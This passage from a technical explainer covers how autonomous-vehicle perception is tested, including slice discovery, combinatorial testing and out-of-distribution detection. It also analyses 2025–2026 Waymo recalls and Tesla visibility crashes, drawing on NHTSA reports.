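where q is how often a scene class occurs per simulated mile and f is the share of those encounters in which the system fails. Paired tests help to check f. They do nothing to check q, which comes from the people who wrote the scenarios, the recordings they chose or the odds that a world model has learned.

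If a scene class occurs once per million miles on the road and the system fails in 5% of encounters, a billion miles of real driving would contain about 50 such failures. If the simulator produces the class only once per 100 million miles, a billion simulated miles would contain half a failure on average, or none if it never produces the class. By the RAND formula, three billion simulated miles without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in the simulator is below one per billion miles. Developers can correct for known differences by weighting each class by its real-world frequency, but this does not work for a class that never appeared in the simulation.

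World models learn from real traffic, but they may still have this problem. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the futures these models generate occur with realistic odds. Eleven models were given up to two seconds of video leading up to each of 200 moments from Argoverse 2, and each model generated 16 continuations per moment. The researchers then measured quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead in the 16 generated videos and in the real one.

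If a model's predicted probabilities are right, the real outcome is another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to hold any rank when it and the 16 generated outcomes are sorted by size. It should be the smallest or largest in 2 of 17 cases, or 11.8%. It actually fell outside the generated range in 28% of cases for the best model, 29.5% for the second-best, NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano, and 61% for the worst. In one example, the real vehicle ahead braked, but it did not brake in any of the 16 futures that the best model generated.

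This is strong evidence that these models get the odds wrong, because the researchers fixed their main analyses before measuring any test video and made the comparison fair by passing the real videos through each model's own image compression. Nine of the eleven models still predicted better than a forecast that ignored the scene. The test did not include Waymo's or Wayve's model, measured motion rather than the appearance of rare objects, and was far too small to check events that happen once per million miles. But a model that underestimates how often the car ahead will brake is a poor basis for estimating a crash rate.

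Some simulated miles do not test perception. *Perception Imitation* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2023) proposes skipping the sensor data and training a second network to imitate a detector's output, including its mistakes, from a simple map of the scene. This saves computing and avoids unrealistic images, so it suits tests of planning. But the map shows only the road, the vehicles and what they hide from view, so the method cannot show how the detector would react to a reflective jacket or an overturned lorry. Waymo does not say how many of its billions of simulated miles required the software to process generated camera and lidar data.

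Stanford HAI concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds that good prediction is not enough, because a safety argument must also state the conditions under which it holds, and world models usually do not represent those conditions explicitly.

It matters much less if a simulator produces some scenes too often or too rarely when developers use it to search for failures, because a confirmed failure needs fixing however often the scene appeared. If a car drives into an overturned lorry in simulation, engineers can put a real lorry on its side on a test track and check whether the system detects it.

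## How to find the patterns a system misses

Suppose a detector misses 2,000 of the 100,000 pedestrians in a test set, or 2%. Among the 200 pedestrians partly hidden by umbrellas, it misses 40, or 20%. Without those 200 people, the overall miss rate would still be 1.96%, so engineers can see the failure only if they measure the miss rate for this group separately. They call a subset of test data whose members share an attribute a *slice*.

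### How many examples a slice needs

If the detector misses a share p of the n people in a slice, a 95% interval for its true miss rate (the Wilson interval) has these two ends:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| People in the slice | Missed | 95% interval for the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 400 | 18% to 22% |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% |
| 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% |
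| 20 | 0 | 0% to 16% |

In a sample of 200 people with umbrellas, the detector clearly misses them more often than it misses pedestrians in general. In a sample of 20 with four misses, it still looks worse than average, but the interval around its miss rate is too wide to show whether a new version has improved. Even if the detector finds all 20, its true miss rate for people with umbrellas could be eight times the average.

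The formula assumes independent examples. Two hundred frames of the same man with an umbrella are worth little more than one.

### Slices by known attributes

In the simplest method, engineers label each pedestrian in the test set with attributes, such as carrying an umbrella, wearing dark clothes or being partly hidden, and compare the miss rate for each attribute with the average. The results are easy to act on because they show which examples to collect. But few driving datasets have labels for such attributes, and adding them by hand is expensive.

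Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, used CLIP to add the labels. CLIP is a network trained on pictures and their captions, so it can match an image to the description that fits it best. The researchers cut each pedestrian out of the picture, used CLIP to assign labels such as "adult" or "young", and searched all single attributes and pairs of attributes for groups with unusually many errors.

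CLIP's labeling mistakes can make a detector's weakness look smaller than it is. Suppose only 60% of the people CLIP labels as having umbrellas really have one. If the detector misses 20% of the people with umbrellas and 2% of those without, its miss rate for the whole labeled group is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2% = 12.8%. Engineers who know the 60% figure can reverse the calculation to recover the 20%. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated the share of correct labels for each attribute by checking 60 examples by hand.

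One test of the correction used celebrity portraits that already had human labels, and a network that should have recognised a person in every picture. According to the human labels, the network did worst on women in hats, with an error rate of 69%. CLIP's labels alone gave an estimate of 38%, which the correction raised to 61%. The correction assumes that the network fails equally often on people CLIP labels correctly and people it labels wrongly. This was not always true in the experiments, since a person who is hard for CLIP to label may also be hard for the network to detect.

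The researchers then tested two networks on pedestrians in public driving datasets:

| Network and test data | Average error rate | Error rate in the worst slice reported | Share of pedestrians in that slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN on BDD100k | 5.7% | 22.1% | 14.2% |
| SETR on Cityscapes | 1.5% | 10.5% | 9.2% |

The weak slices often involved people who were partly hidden or had a particular clothing or skin colour. The skin-colour result on Cityscapes is weak evidence, because only about 55% of the people CLIP labelled as having dark skin actually did. CLIP may partly have been responding to poor light in grey, dim images. The study also left out pedestrians who were small in the image, so it provides little evidence about people far away.

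The method can find only weaknesses tied to attributes on its list. If nobody lists umbrellas, the 40 missed people stay scattered across other slices.

### Automatic slice discovery

Slice discovery methods use *features* instead of a list. Features are the long rows of numbers that a network calculates from each image, and images with similar content usually have similar features. *Domino* (2022) describes a method that takes labelled images and a trained network, and returns groups of images on which the network does badly. It groups the images by their features and the network's errors at the same time. If images of people with umbrellas have similar features, many of the 40 misses will end up in one group, and an engineer can look at the pictures and name the pattern.

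*Domino* uses CLIP's features, while a method called Spotlight uses those of the tested network. If that network has learned nothing about umbrellas, it may give people with umbrellas no features in common, and Spotlight would then spread the network's failures to detect them over several groups.

Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three such methods on the celebrity portraits. *Domino*'s top group contained 64% of the people the network had missed, which is too broad to be very useful. Spotlight's group was narrower but came without a description, and its intersection over union with each of the five weakest known slices was only about 0.3. This comparison is a little unfair to slice discovery methods, because they are mainly meant to find patterns outside the known list.

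*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from these groups. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 everyday photographs, either grouped by *Domino*, grouped by another method called PlaneSpot, or drawn at random from the network's errors, and described where they thought the network failed. The researchers then found more images that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

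Of the 136 descriptions the researchers could check, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for *Domino*, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, but only the difference between *Domino* and random errors was statistically significant. The photographs showed things like giraffes and broccoli, and engineers who know their own driving data might do better. Still, when three people saw the same group, they all gave the same description only 25% of the time.

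Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two discovery methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the methods tend to select errors. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 1,000 people standing beside red cars, which is exactly its average rate. A group of those 20 would look like a clear pattern, even though red cars don't make the detector miss more people.

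Some newer tools use language models to describe the groups. *VISLIX* (2025) generates written summaries of the errors and lets engineers search for slices interactively. A better summary may save time, but engineers still have to test it on both the people the detector found and those it missed.

### Combinations of conditions

A detector may handle umbrellas and darkness separately but fail when they occur together. There are usually too many combinations to test them all, so *combinatorial testing* uses a small set of tests that includes every pair of conditions, or every group of three, at least once.

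In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues give an example from Bosch in which a child crosses the road at a junction. They describe the scene with ten features, including the time of day, the road surface and whether it is raining. After they exclude wet or icy roads without reflections, 9,216 combinations remain.

| What the tests have to include | Tests needed |
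|---|---|
| Every pair of conditions | 21 |
| Every group of three | 73 |
| Every group of four | 210 |
| Every group of six | 1,224 |
| Every full combination | 9,216 |

A few tests can cover every pair because one test of ten features covers 45 pairs. At least 20 tests are needed, since five road surfaces and four times of day already make 20 pairs. Ordinary recording is less efficient. When Gladisch and colleagues drew 21 tests at random, they missed about 28 of the 321 possible pairs, and even 50 random tests missed about three. Their eight existing scenes covered 175 pairs, and their software worked out 15 more scenes that would cover the rest. Developers can use such a list to decide what to record next.

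Testing small combinations of factors finds most failures in conventional software. *Combinatorial testing*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, explains that one or two factors trigger most failures, and that researchers have never found a failure that needed more than six. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites evidence that combinations of two to four factors reveal more than 90% of software failures, but recommends adding random tests for the rest.

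This is less certain for neural networks. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, updated in June 2026, calls testing them an unsolved problem. It also describes a fatal crash that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Tests that cover every pair of factors could easily miss such a case. In the Bosch example, the 21 tests include at most 45% of all groups of four.

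One image of each combination is also not enough. If a detector misses 20% of people with umbrellas at night, one image has only a 20% chance of revealing the problem. For a 95% chance, engineers need 14 different images of that combination. Fourteen images for each of the 21 tests would be 294 images, which is still very few. However, these tests will check umbrellas systematically only if someone has listed them as a condition.

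### Scenes in which one thing changes

Slices can reveal a weakness without revealing its cause. People carry umbrellas mostly in the rain, so a detector that performs poorly on people with umbrellas might be failing because of poor light or drops on the lens. To separate these causes, engineers can test it on two versions of a scene that differ only in the umbrella.

*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) describes a way to make such images. The researchers start with an overhead plan of a road and choose the position, angle, type, colour and size of two cars. Software converts the plan into a view from the road, and an image generator adds the surroundings. The researchers made 1,200 scenes, with nine versions of each that differed in random details.

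Each of the nine versions gets a value, the detector's highest confidence that a car was present in the right place. The score is 1 minus the median of these values, so one bad image has little effect, but an error in most versions gives a high score.

| Detector | Average precision on everyday photographs | Error score on the two-car scenes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 72.0% | 31.5% |
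| RT-DETR-l | 70.6% | 17.6% |
| FasterRCNN2 | 67.4% | 11.2% |
| YOLOv8n | 52.4% | 43.2% |
| YOLOv5n | 45.2% | 49.5% |

YOLOv5x6 was the best of these detectors on ordinary photographs, but its error score on the generated scenes was nearly three times that of FasterRCNN2. Part of the difference may come from how the score is calculated, because it penalises low confidence even when the detector finds the car. A detector that assigns low confidence to correct detections will therefore look worse than one that assigns high confidence to everything.

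Individual scenes provide clearer evidence. YOLOv5x6 classified a partly hidden sports car on a snowy street as a boat. FasterRCNN2 made the same mistake with a black sports car behind a green SUV near a lake, but classified the car correctly when the researchers changed its colour. YOLOv5n's confidence in detecting a partly hidden blue car fell from 32% to zero when the car in front covered slightly more of it. Sports cars were the hardest type for four of the five detectors.

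To check whether such results also hold for real images, Boreiko and colleagues made 600 pictures by cutting cars out of photographs and sliding one in front of another. They compared the effect of occlusion in these pictures with its effect in the generated scenes. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the results were in exactly the same order for both kinds of image.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The comparison covered only cars seen from the side, and varied only how much of one car the other hid. The real photographs were also edited. A rank correlation compares only the order of the errors, so it could be perfect even if the generated images doubled every error. The result does not show that the colour of a car or a snowy background has the same effect on a real road as in the generated images.

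A computer can also search for combinations of attributes that cause errors. ICCV Daily (2023), a conference magazine, describes a system called PromptAttack, which found that an image classifier failed on small orange minivans seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. Few people would have thought to test that combination. But someone still had to supply the colours, sizes and backgrounds for the search, and the image generator had to draw them correctly.

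### Comparing sensors, models and annotators

Comparing camera and lidar detections can reveal a network's confident errors in unlabelled recordings, even when engineers don't know in advance what to look for. Comparing two camera networks can also help. Abrecht and colleagues note that networks with the same overall performance may have completely different weaknesses.

The overlap between two detectors also gives an estimate of how many people both missed. Suppose the camera network finds 960 pedestrians and the lidar network finds 900, and 870 of these are the same people, so together they have found 990. If their misses are unrelated, the camera network should find the same share of all pedestrians as of those the lidar network found, which is 870 out of 900. The total is then about 960 × 900 / 870 = 993, so both networks missed about three people.

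However, detectors often miss the same people. If 20 pedestrians behind a wet hedge are invisible to both sensors, the estimate will still be three.

Independent relabelling can find errors in the labels. Engineers give a sample of images to new annotators, who do not see the existing boxes or the detector's answers. They then compare the two sets of labels and settle the differences. Suppose the original annotators labelled 200 people with umbrellas, and the detector missed 40 of them, a miss rate of 20%. If the new annotators find another 30 people with umbrellas, all of whom the detector also missed, the true miss rate is 70 out of 230, or about 30%.

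Wrong labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. If it finds a pedestrian the annotators overlooked, the test counts that detection as a false positive. Relabelling corrects both kinds of error, but it is slow, and new annotators will repeat the old mistakes if they follow the same instructions. They also can't label a person who is too dark or blurred to see.

### Benchmarks made of rare scenes

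Researchers have collected rare objects and scenes into public test sets. CODA is for testing detectors on real road scenes with unusual objects. WOD-E2E, the Waymo collection described in the first section, is for testing systems that plan a car's path in unusual driving situations. A bad result on CODA therefore suggests a perception problem, whereas a bad path on WOD-E2E could also come from errors in prediction or planning.

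These sets are a much harder test than ordinary traffic, but they may still have few examples of each kind of scene. If the 1,505 test segments in WOD-E2E were split evenly among 50 kinds, each kind would have about 30. Even if a system handled all 30 correctly, its true failure rate on that kind of scene could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

The average score also can't be used to estimate how often a car will fail on the road, because a rare-scene collection deliberately contains far more rare scenes than a car would encounter in normal driving. The collection is more useful as a list of known problems. Abrecht and colleagues warn that when developers test one version after another on the same hidden test set, information about the set leaks into their choices and the score becomes less reliable.

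### Detecting unfamiliar input

An *out-of-distribution detector* estimates how much an input differs from the training data. A car could use it to drive more cautiously when the difference is large, and developers could use it to choose which recordings to label.

The simplest version looks for low confidence. A classifier first gives every class a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages. For class i with raw score sᵢ, the usual formula is

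confidence = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Suppose a pedestrian gets raw scores of 1 for vehicle, 6 for pedestrian and 2 for cyclist, which gives a 97.6% confidence for pedestrian. A horse might get −9, −4 and −8, which sugg
est that it doesn't resemble any of the classes. But confidence depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same in both cases, so the system also classifies the horse as a pedestrian with 97.6% confidence.

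Better methods use information that the percentages leave out. One sums the exponentials of the raw scores, and the total for the horse is about 22,000 times smaller than for the pedestrian. Another measures how far the input's features are from the nearest training features. A third runs the network several times with different parts switched off at random, or runs several separately trained networks, and checks how much the answers vary.

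None of these methods reliably catches a confident mistake. In the earlier example of people in yellow raincoats, the network mislabelled them as road signs with a confidence of about 0.95. If it had learned to treat yellow as a feature of road signs, the people's raw scores would be high and their features would lie close to those of real signs. Several networks trained on the same data might all agree on the wrong label. Abrecht and colleagues describe a similar case in which researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey and a network classified the monkey as a person, presumably because guitars are usually held by people.

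Abrecht and colleagues also point out that a network's estimates of its own uncertainty can be wrong for the same reasons as its other outputs. Developers can adjust confidence values to match how often the network is right, but the adjusted values are less accurate on unfamiliar data, where developers need them most.

Benchmarks often set the detector to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure what share of familiar ones it flags by mistake. Suppose that share is only 5%, and 10 of every million objects on the road are unfamiliar. The detector will catch nine or ten of them, along with about 50,000 ordinary objects. A car cannot brake for all of these, but developers looking for unfamiliar objects in recordings would have about 50,000 to search instead of a million.

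An unfamiliar input may also be harmless. A new advertisement on a bus can look very different from the training data without making the bus harder to detect. Conversely, a slightly unusual pedestrian may look familiar enough to pass the check and still be missed.

### When a weak slice is only chance

When enough slices are searched, some will look bad by chance. With nine yes-or-no attributes, there are 162 slices defined by one or two of them. With 40, there are 3,200, and slices defined by three attributes add another 79,040.

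Suppose the detector has a 2% chance of missing each person, whatever the slice. About one in 1,700 slices of 20 people would then have four or more misses. An engineer who tested only the umbrella slice would be right to take four misses seriously, but one who searched 3,200 slices of this size should expect about two such results by chance alone.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of slices. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, engineers would test each of the 3,200 slices at a threshold of 0.05 / 3,200, or about 0.0016%. A slice of 20 people would then need at least six misses to be flagged. The original umbrella slice, with 40 misses out of 200, would pass the test easily. If engineers can tolerate some false alarms, they can instead limit the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms,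 which lets them find more real weaknesses.

The correction helps to decide whether a slice is really weak, but the measured miss rate will usually still be too high, because engineers chose the slice for looking bad and it looked bad partly by chance. Suppose they test 1,000 slices of 100 people each, and the true miss rate is 2% in all of them. The worst slice will probably have seven or eight misses. On new data it would have about two, and developers who had retrained the network in the meantime might wrongly credit the retraining for the drop.

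Developers should therefore confirm a suspected weakness on people who played no part in the search, preferably from other days and places. This takes fewer examples than the search because they are testing only one slice. With 50 new people, a detector that truly misses 20% will miss at least five in 98% of cases, while one that misses 2% will miss that many in only 0.3% of cases. If one pedestrian in 500 has an umbrella, developers will need to look through about 25,000 pedestrians to find those 50, unless they stage the scenes themselves.

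### Finding a pattern that nobody has named

Attribute slices and combinatorial tests can reveal an unexpected effect of combining two listed conditions, as in the minivan example, but they are of little help with a condition nobody thought to list, such as umbrellas. Controlled scenes have the same limit. *HiBug2* (2025) tries to get around it by generating attributes automatically and predicting weak slices that are not yet in the data. A language model could well suggest umbrellas, but it is more likely to suggest things people often write about than an odd weakness of one network.

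*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) tests networks with written descriptions instead of images. This works for networks that produce similar features for an image and its description, and it can cover scenes missing from the test images, but a person or software still has to write the descriptions. The paper also reports that *Domino* finds only slices present in the data it receives and misses errors that appear when conditions change.

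Sensor disagreement, model disagreement and relabelling are the most promising ways to find a pattern nobody has identified yet, because they can show that the detector missed someone even when nobody knows why. Slice discovery can then group similar misses, and a person can suggest what they have in common and test that on new images. An out-of-distribution detector can supply more examples when the missed objects look unfamiliar, but not when the network confidently mistakes them for something familiar.

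These methods all require enough examples of a pattern. Forty missed pedestrians may form a visible group, but if a pattern affects one pedestrian in a million, there is about a 90% chance that a test set of 100,000 pedestrians contains no examples of it. To find some, developers would have to search the much larger collection of unlabelled recordings from their fleet. None of these methods works for scenes that no car has recorded and nobody has described. Developers can only estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of encountering such unseen scenes.

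## What failures on public roads in 2025 and 2026 revealed

When a self-driving car makes a mistake on a public road, its developer has to find the cause, add training data or change a rule, update the software, and check that the mistake has stopped. This work can be wasted if the developer gets the cause wrong. For example, if a car detected a school bus correctly and the error was in its decision to drive on, training it on thousands more pictures of school buses may not fix the problem.

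Waymo and Tesla both made such repairs in 2025 and 2026, and NHTSA published much of the paperwork. Waymo wrote its own recall reports, so their explanations come from an interested party, but the reports include dates, counts and causes that news coverage often lacks.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives media reports as the reason. The Austin school district then documented 19 violations. In one of them, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had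 crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

Waymo had also noticed the problem, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report a defect. Its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October its engineers investigated why such cases had become more common.

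They traced the increase to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's cars have a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that was stopping or had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and moved the car to clear the road. If this diagnosis is right, the cars detected the bus and its signals but failed in prediction and planning.

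The problem had not appeared in the fleet's earlier driving. According to NHTSA, the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding 2 million each week. The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some of that time without causing this behaviour. The faulty release then led to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet drove roughly 17 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, or about 1.4 million per citation. Waymo's tests before the release evidently either did not include this kind of encounter or did not reproduce how the new predictions and the old rule would interact.

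WIRED reported in March 2026 on an attempt in Austin to supply Waymo with training examples. If Waymo's diagnosis is correct, recordings of whole encounters with a school bus, from the first flashing light until the stop arm folds back, would have been more useful than extra pictures of buses, which would have made little difference. Engineers could have used the recordings to train the prediction module and to test every new release.

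Waymo installed a software fix on all its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin district reported five incidents in November, some of which may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* also reports a violation on 1 December, by which time all the cars had the update. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools when children arrive and leave. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026, according to School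 Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026).

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update from almost a year earlier had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

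The fact that most of the incidents happened after the fix doesn't show that it failed, because the fleet also drove much farther in that period. Between mid-November 2025 and the end of June 2026, it covered roughly 135 million miles, about eight times as far as it had with the faulty release. The incident rate per mile would have dropped by nearly 90% if slightly more than half of the incidents fell in that period, but would have hardly changed if nine out of ten did. Incident counts from before and after the fix would show how much the rate changed, preferably together with the number of stopped buses the cars met.

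Waymo's cars received the 12 citations within about seven weeks. At that rate, they would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November 2026. Waymo's reply that they received none is therefore good evidence of improvement, provided that the cars drove near schools as much as before and the authorities were just as ready to issue citations. It is weaker evidence that the cars no longer pass stopped buses, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees it and follows it up.

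Nobody has yet explained the violations that followed the update. Waymo may have fixed only one of several faults that could make a car drive on, or a later release may have brought the problem back. The recall report describes cars that slow or stop and then proceed. A car that failed to detect the stop arm would need a different repair.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways only in late 2025, according to the Clubic news article *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute*. Most of the 271 million driverless miles its fleet had covered by June 2026 therefore gave it little experience of closed freeway lanes.

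The record for the spring comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). For the autumn, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) and the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describe a second recall report, 26E086.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information on closures |
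| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again the next day |
| 16 to 29 June | None listed | Updated the software, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed lanes | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

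Waymo says that in the May incidents the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better training data could help a network recognise the zone, but it would not stop a planner from swerving into a closed lane to avoid something else. The Phoenix cases point more clearly to perception, since Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. Maps also played a part, because these closures were planned in advance and could have been included in the cars' maps.

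In its June update, Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also took steps to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more. The update made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that his robotaxi had sped up in one in May, despite the signs and flashing lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

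A row of cones is hard for a self-driving car because the car has to infer from their arrangement that nobody may drive between them. A perception system can detect every cone, place each one correctly and correctly report that the space between them is free, yet miss this meaning. It would still get a perfect score on a test that measures only the detection of single objects. If the cones stand 15 metres apart, a car travelling at 65 miles per hour passes a new gap about every half second.

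According to Clubic, Philip Koopman told The Verge that Waymo has had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to end-to-end learning. He said this is because a system that learns from examples can fail when something familiar appears in an unusual context. His explanation fits the incidents well and matches his earlier example of a worker holding a stop sign. But Waymo says its system still outputs explicit objects and checks each planned path separately. Its recall reports do not list the design as a cause, and a system with hand-written rules can also miss a gap between cones.

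The 13 incidents in spring happened on only three dates. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a single night can produce seven incidents. Counting dates is therefore a safer way to judge a fix than counting cars. Three dates in 38 days is about one every 13 days. At that rate, and with the same amount of freeway driving, Waymo would have needed about 38 days without an incident to be 95% confident that the update had helped at all. Showing that it had cut the rate to a tenth would have taken more than a year.

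Waymo began to return to freeways nine days after it started installing the update. It may have had better evidence from simulation or closed tracks, but its report to NHTSA describes none. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described a gradual return in late July, so Waymo may have done little freeway driving over the summer. The incidents from October onwards involved cones, patrol cars and construction vehicles, which suggests the earlier update did not cover enough variations.

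On 6 November, the day Waymo narrowed its freeway operations, another of its cars tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. Five days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing this manoeuvre and three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame. It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

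Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its November recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it announced the recall.

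Speed makes these mistakes more dangerous. In a city, a robotaxi that can't interpret a scene can usually brake and wait for a remote assistant. At 65 miles per hour, it covers about 145 metres in the five seconds an assistant might need to understand the scene, and stopping in a live lane is also dangerous.

### A flooded road and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

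The car therefore detected the water, and the obvious fault was its decision to continue. Perception may also have contributed, because measuring water's depth is much harder than detecting it. Cameras and lidar can locate the surface but may not detect the road beneath. If the car had an accurate record of the road's height from a dry day, it could estimate the depth by comparing that height with the water's surface. Without that record, it may be unable to tell a puddle from a metre of water, and it would be useless in the rain if it stopped for both.

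Waymo first responded on the day of the incident by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not make the cars better at judging water, and it depends on predicting where floods will happen. CBS News reports that in May the company paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the restrictions were apparently not enough. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo still had to describe the final remedy.

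The recall on manual traffic control concerns a police signal that the software recognised and then, in effect, stopped obeying. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. An update meant to make the cars respond better to such signals was complete on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

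The car classified the officer's gesture correctly but stopped following the instruction while the officer was out of sight, so a test on single images could not reveal this fault. Uber's software lost information in a similar way before the Tempe crash. To test for such faults, developers need sequences in which an important object disappears for a few seconds but the right action stays the same. Waymo identified only one collision with this cause and began installing the update about four months after it, whereas the first school bus update took about six weeks from the first known case.

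### Tesla in fog, glare and dust

The clearest perception failures in the public record involve Tesla's supervised driving system. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating four crashes in poor visibility, which Tesla had reported under the agency's crash reporting rules. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The first stage of the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

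Tesla stopped using radar in mid-2021 and relied on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility was too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

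Fog shows how a system can miss its own blindness. In uniform fog, the contrast of a dark object against its background fades with distance d roughly as

remaining contrast = e^(−3d / V)

where V is the visibility, the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. The table compares a light haze with fog.

| Distance to the object | Contrast left in haze (V = 1,000 m) | Contrast left in fog (V = 150 m) |
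|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 91% | 55% |
| 80 m | 79% | 20% |
| 117 m | 70% | 10% |
| 150 m | 64% | 5% |

A car travelling at 70 miles per hour needs about 117 metres to stop if it takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard. If its network needs 20% of the contrast to detect a vehicle, it will detect a stationary car in the fog only at 80 metres, which is too late to stop. The lane markings 30 metres ahead are still clear enough for the system to follow easily, so software that assesses the image as a whole may detect no problem.

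A network also cannot distinguish an empty distant road from a hidden one in a single image, and it detects no vehicle in either case. To avoid this mistake, it would need a separate estimate of how far it can see, for example from the most distant markings or signs it can detect. Glare is harder to handle in one respect, because the sun may wash out only the small part of the image that contains the vehicle ahead. Dust can cover the road within a second or two, which leaves little time for a warning even if the software reacts at once.

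The warning software needs a threshold too. If it checks the view once per second and wrongly reports poor visibility in 1% of checks when the view is clear, the driver will get about 36 false warnings per hour of clear driving. As with out-of-distribution detectors, a stricter threshold would miss more cases of poor visibility, but drivers start to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

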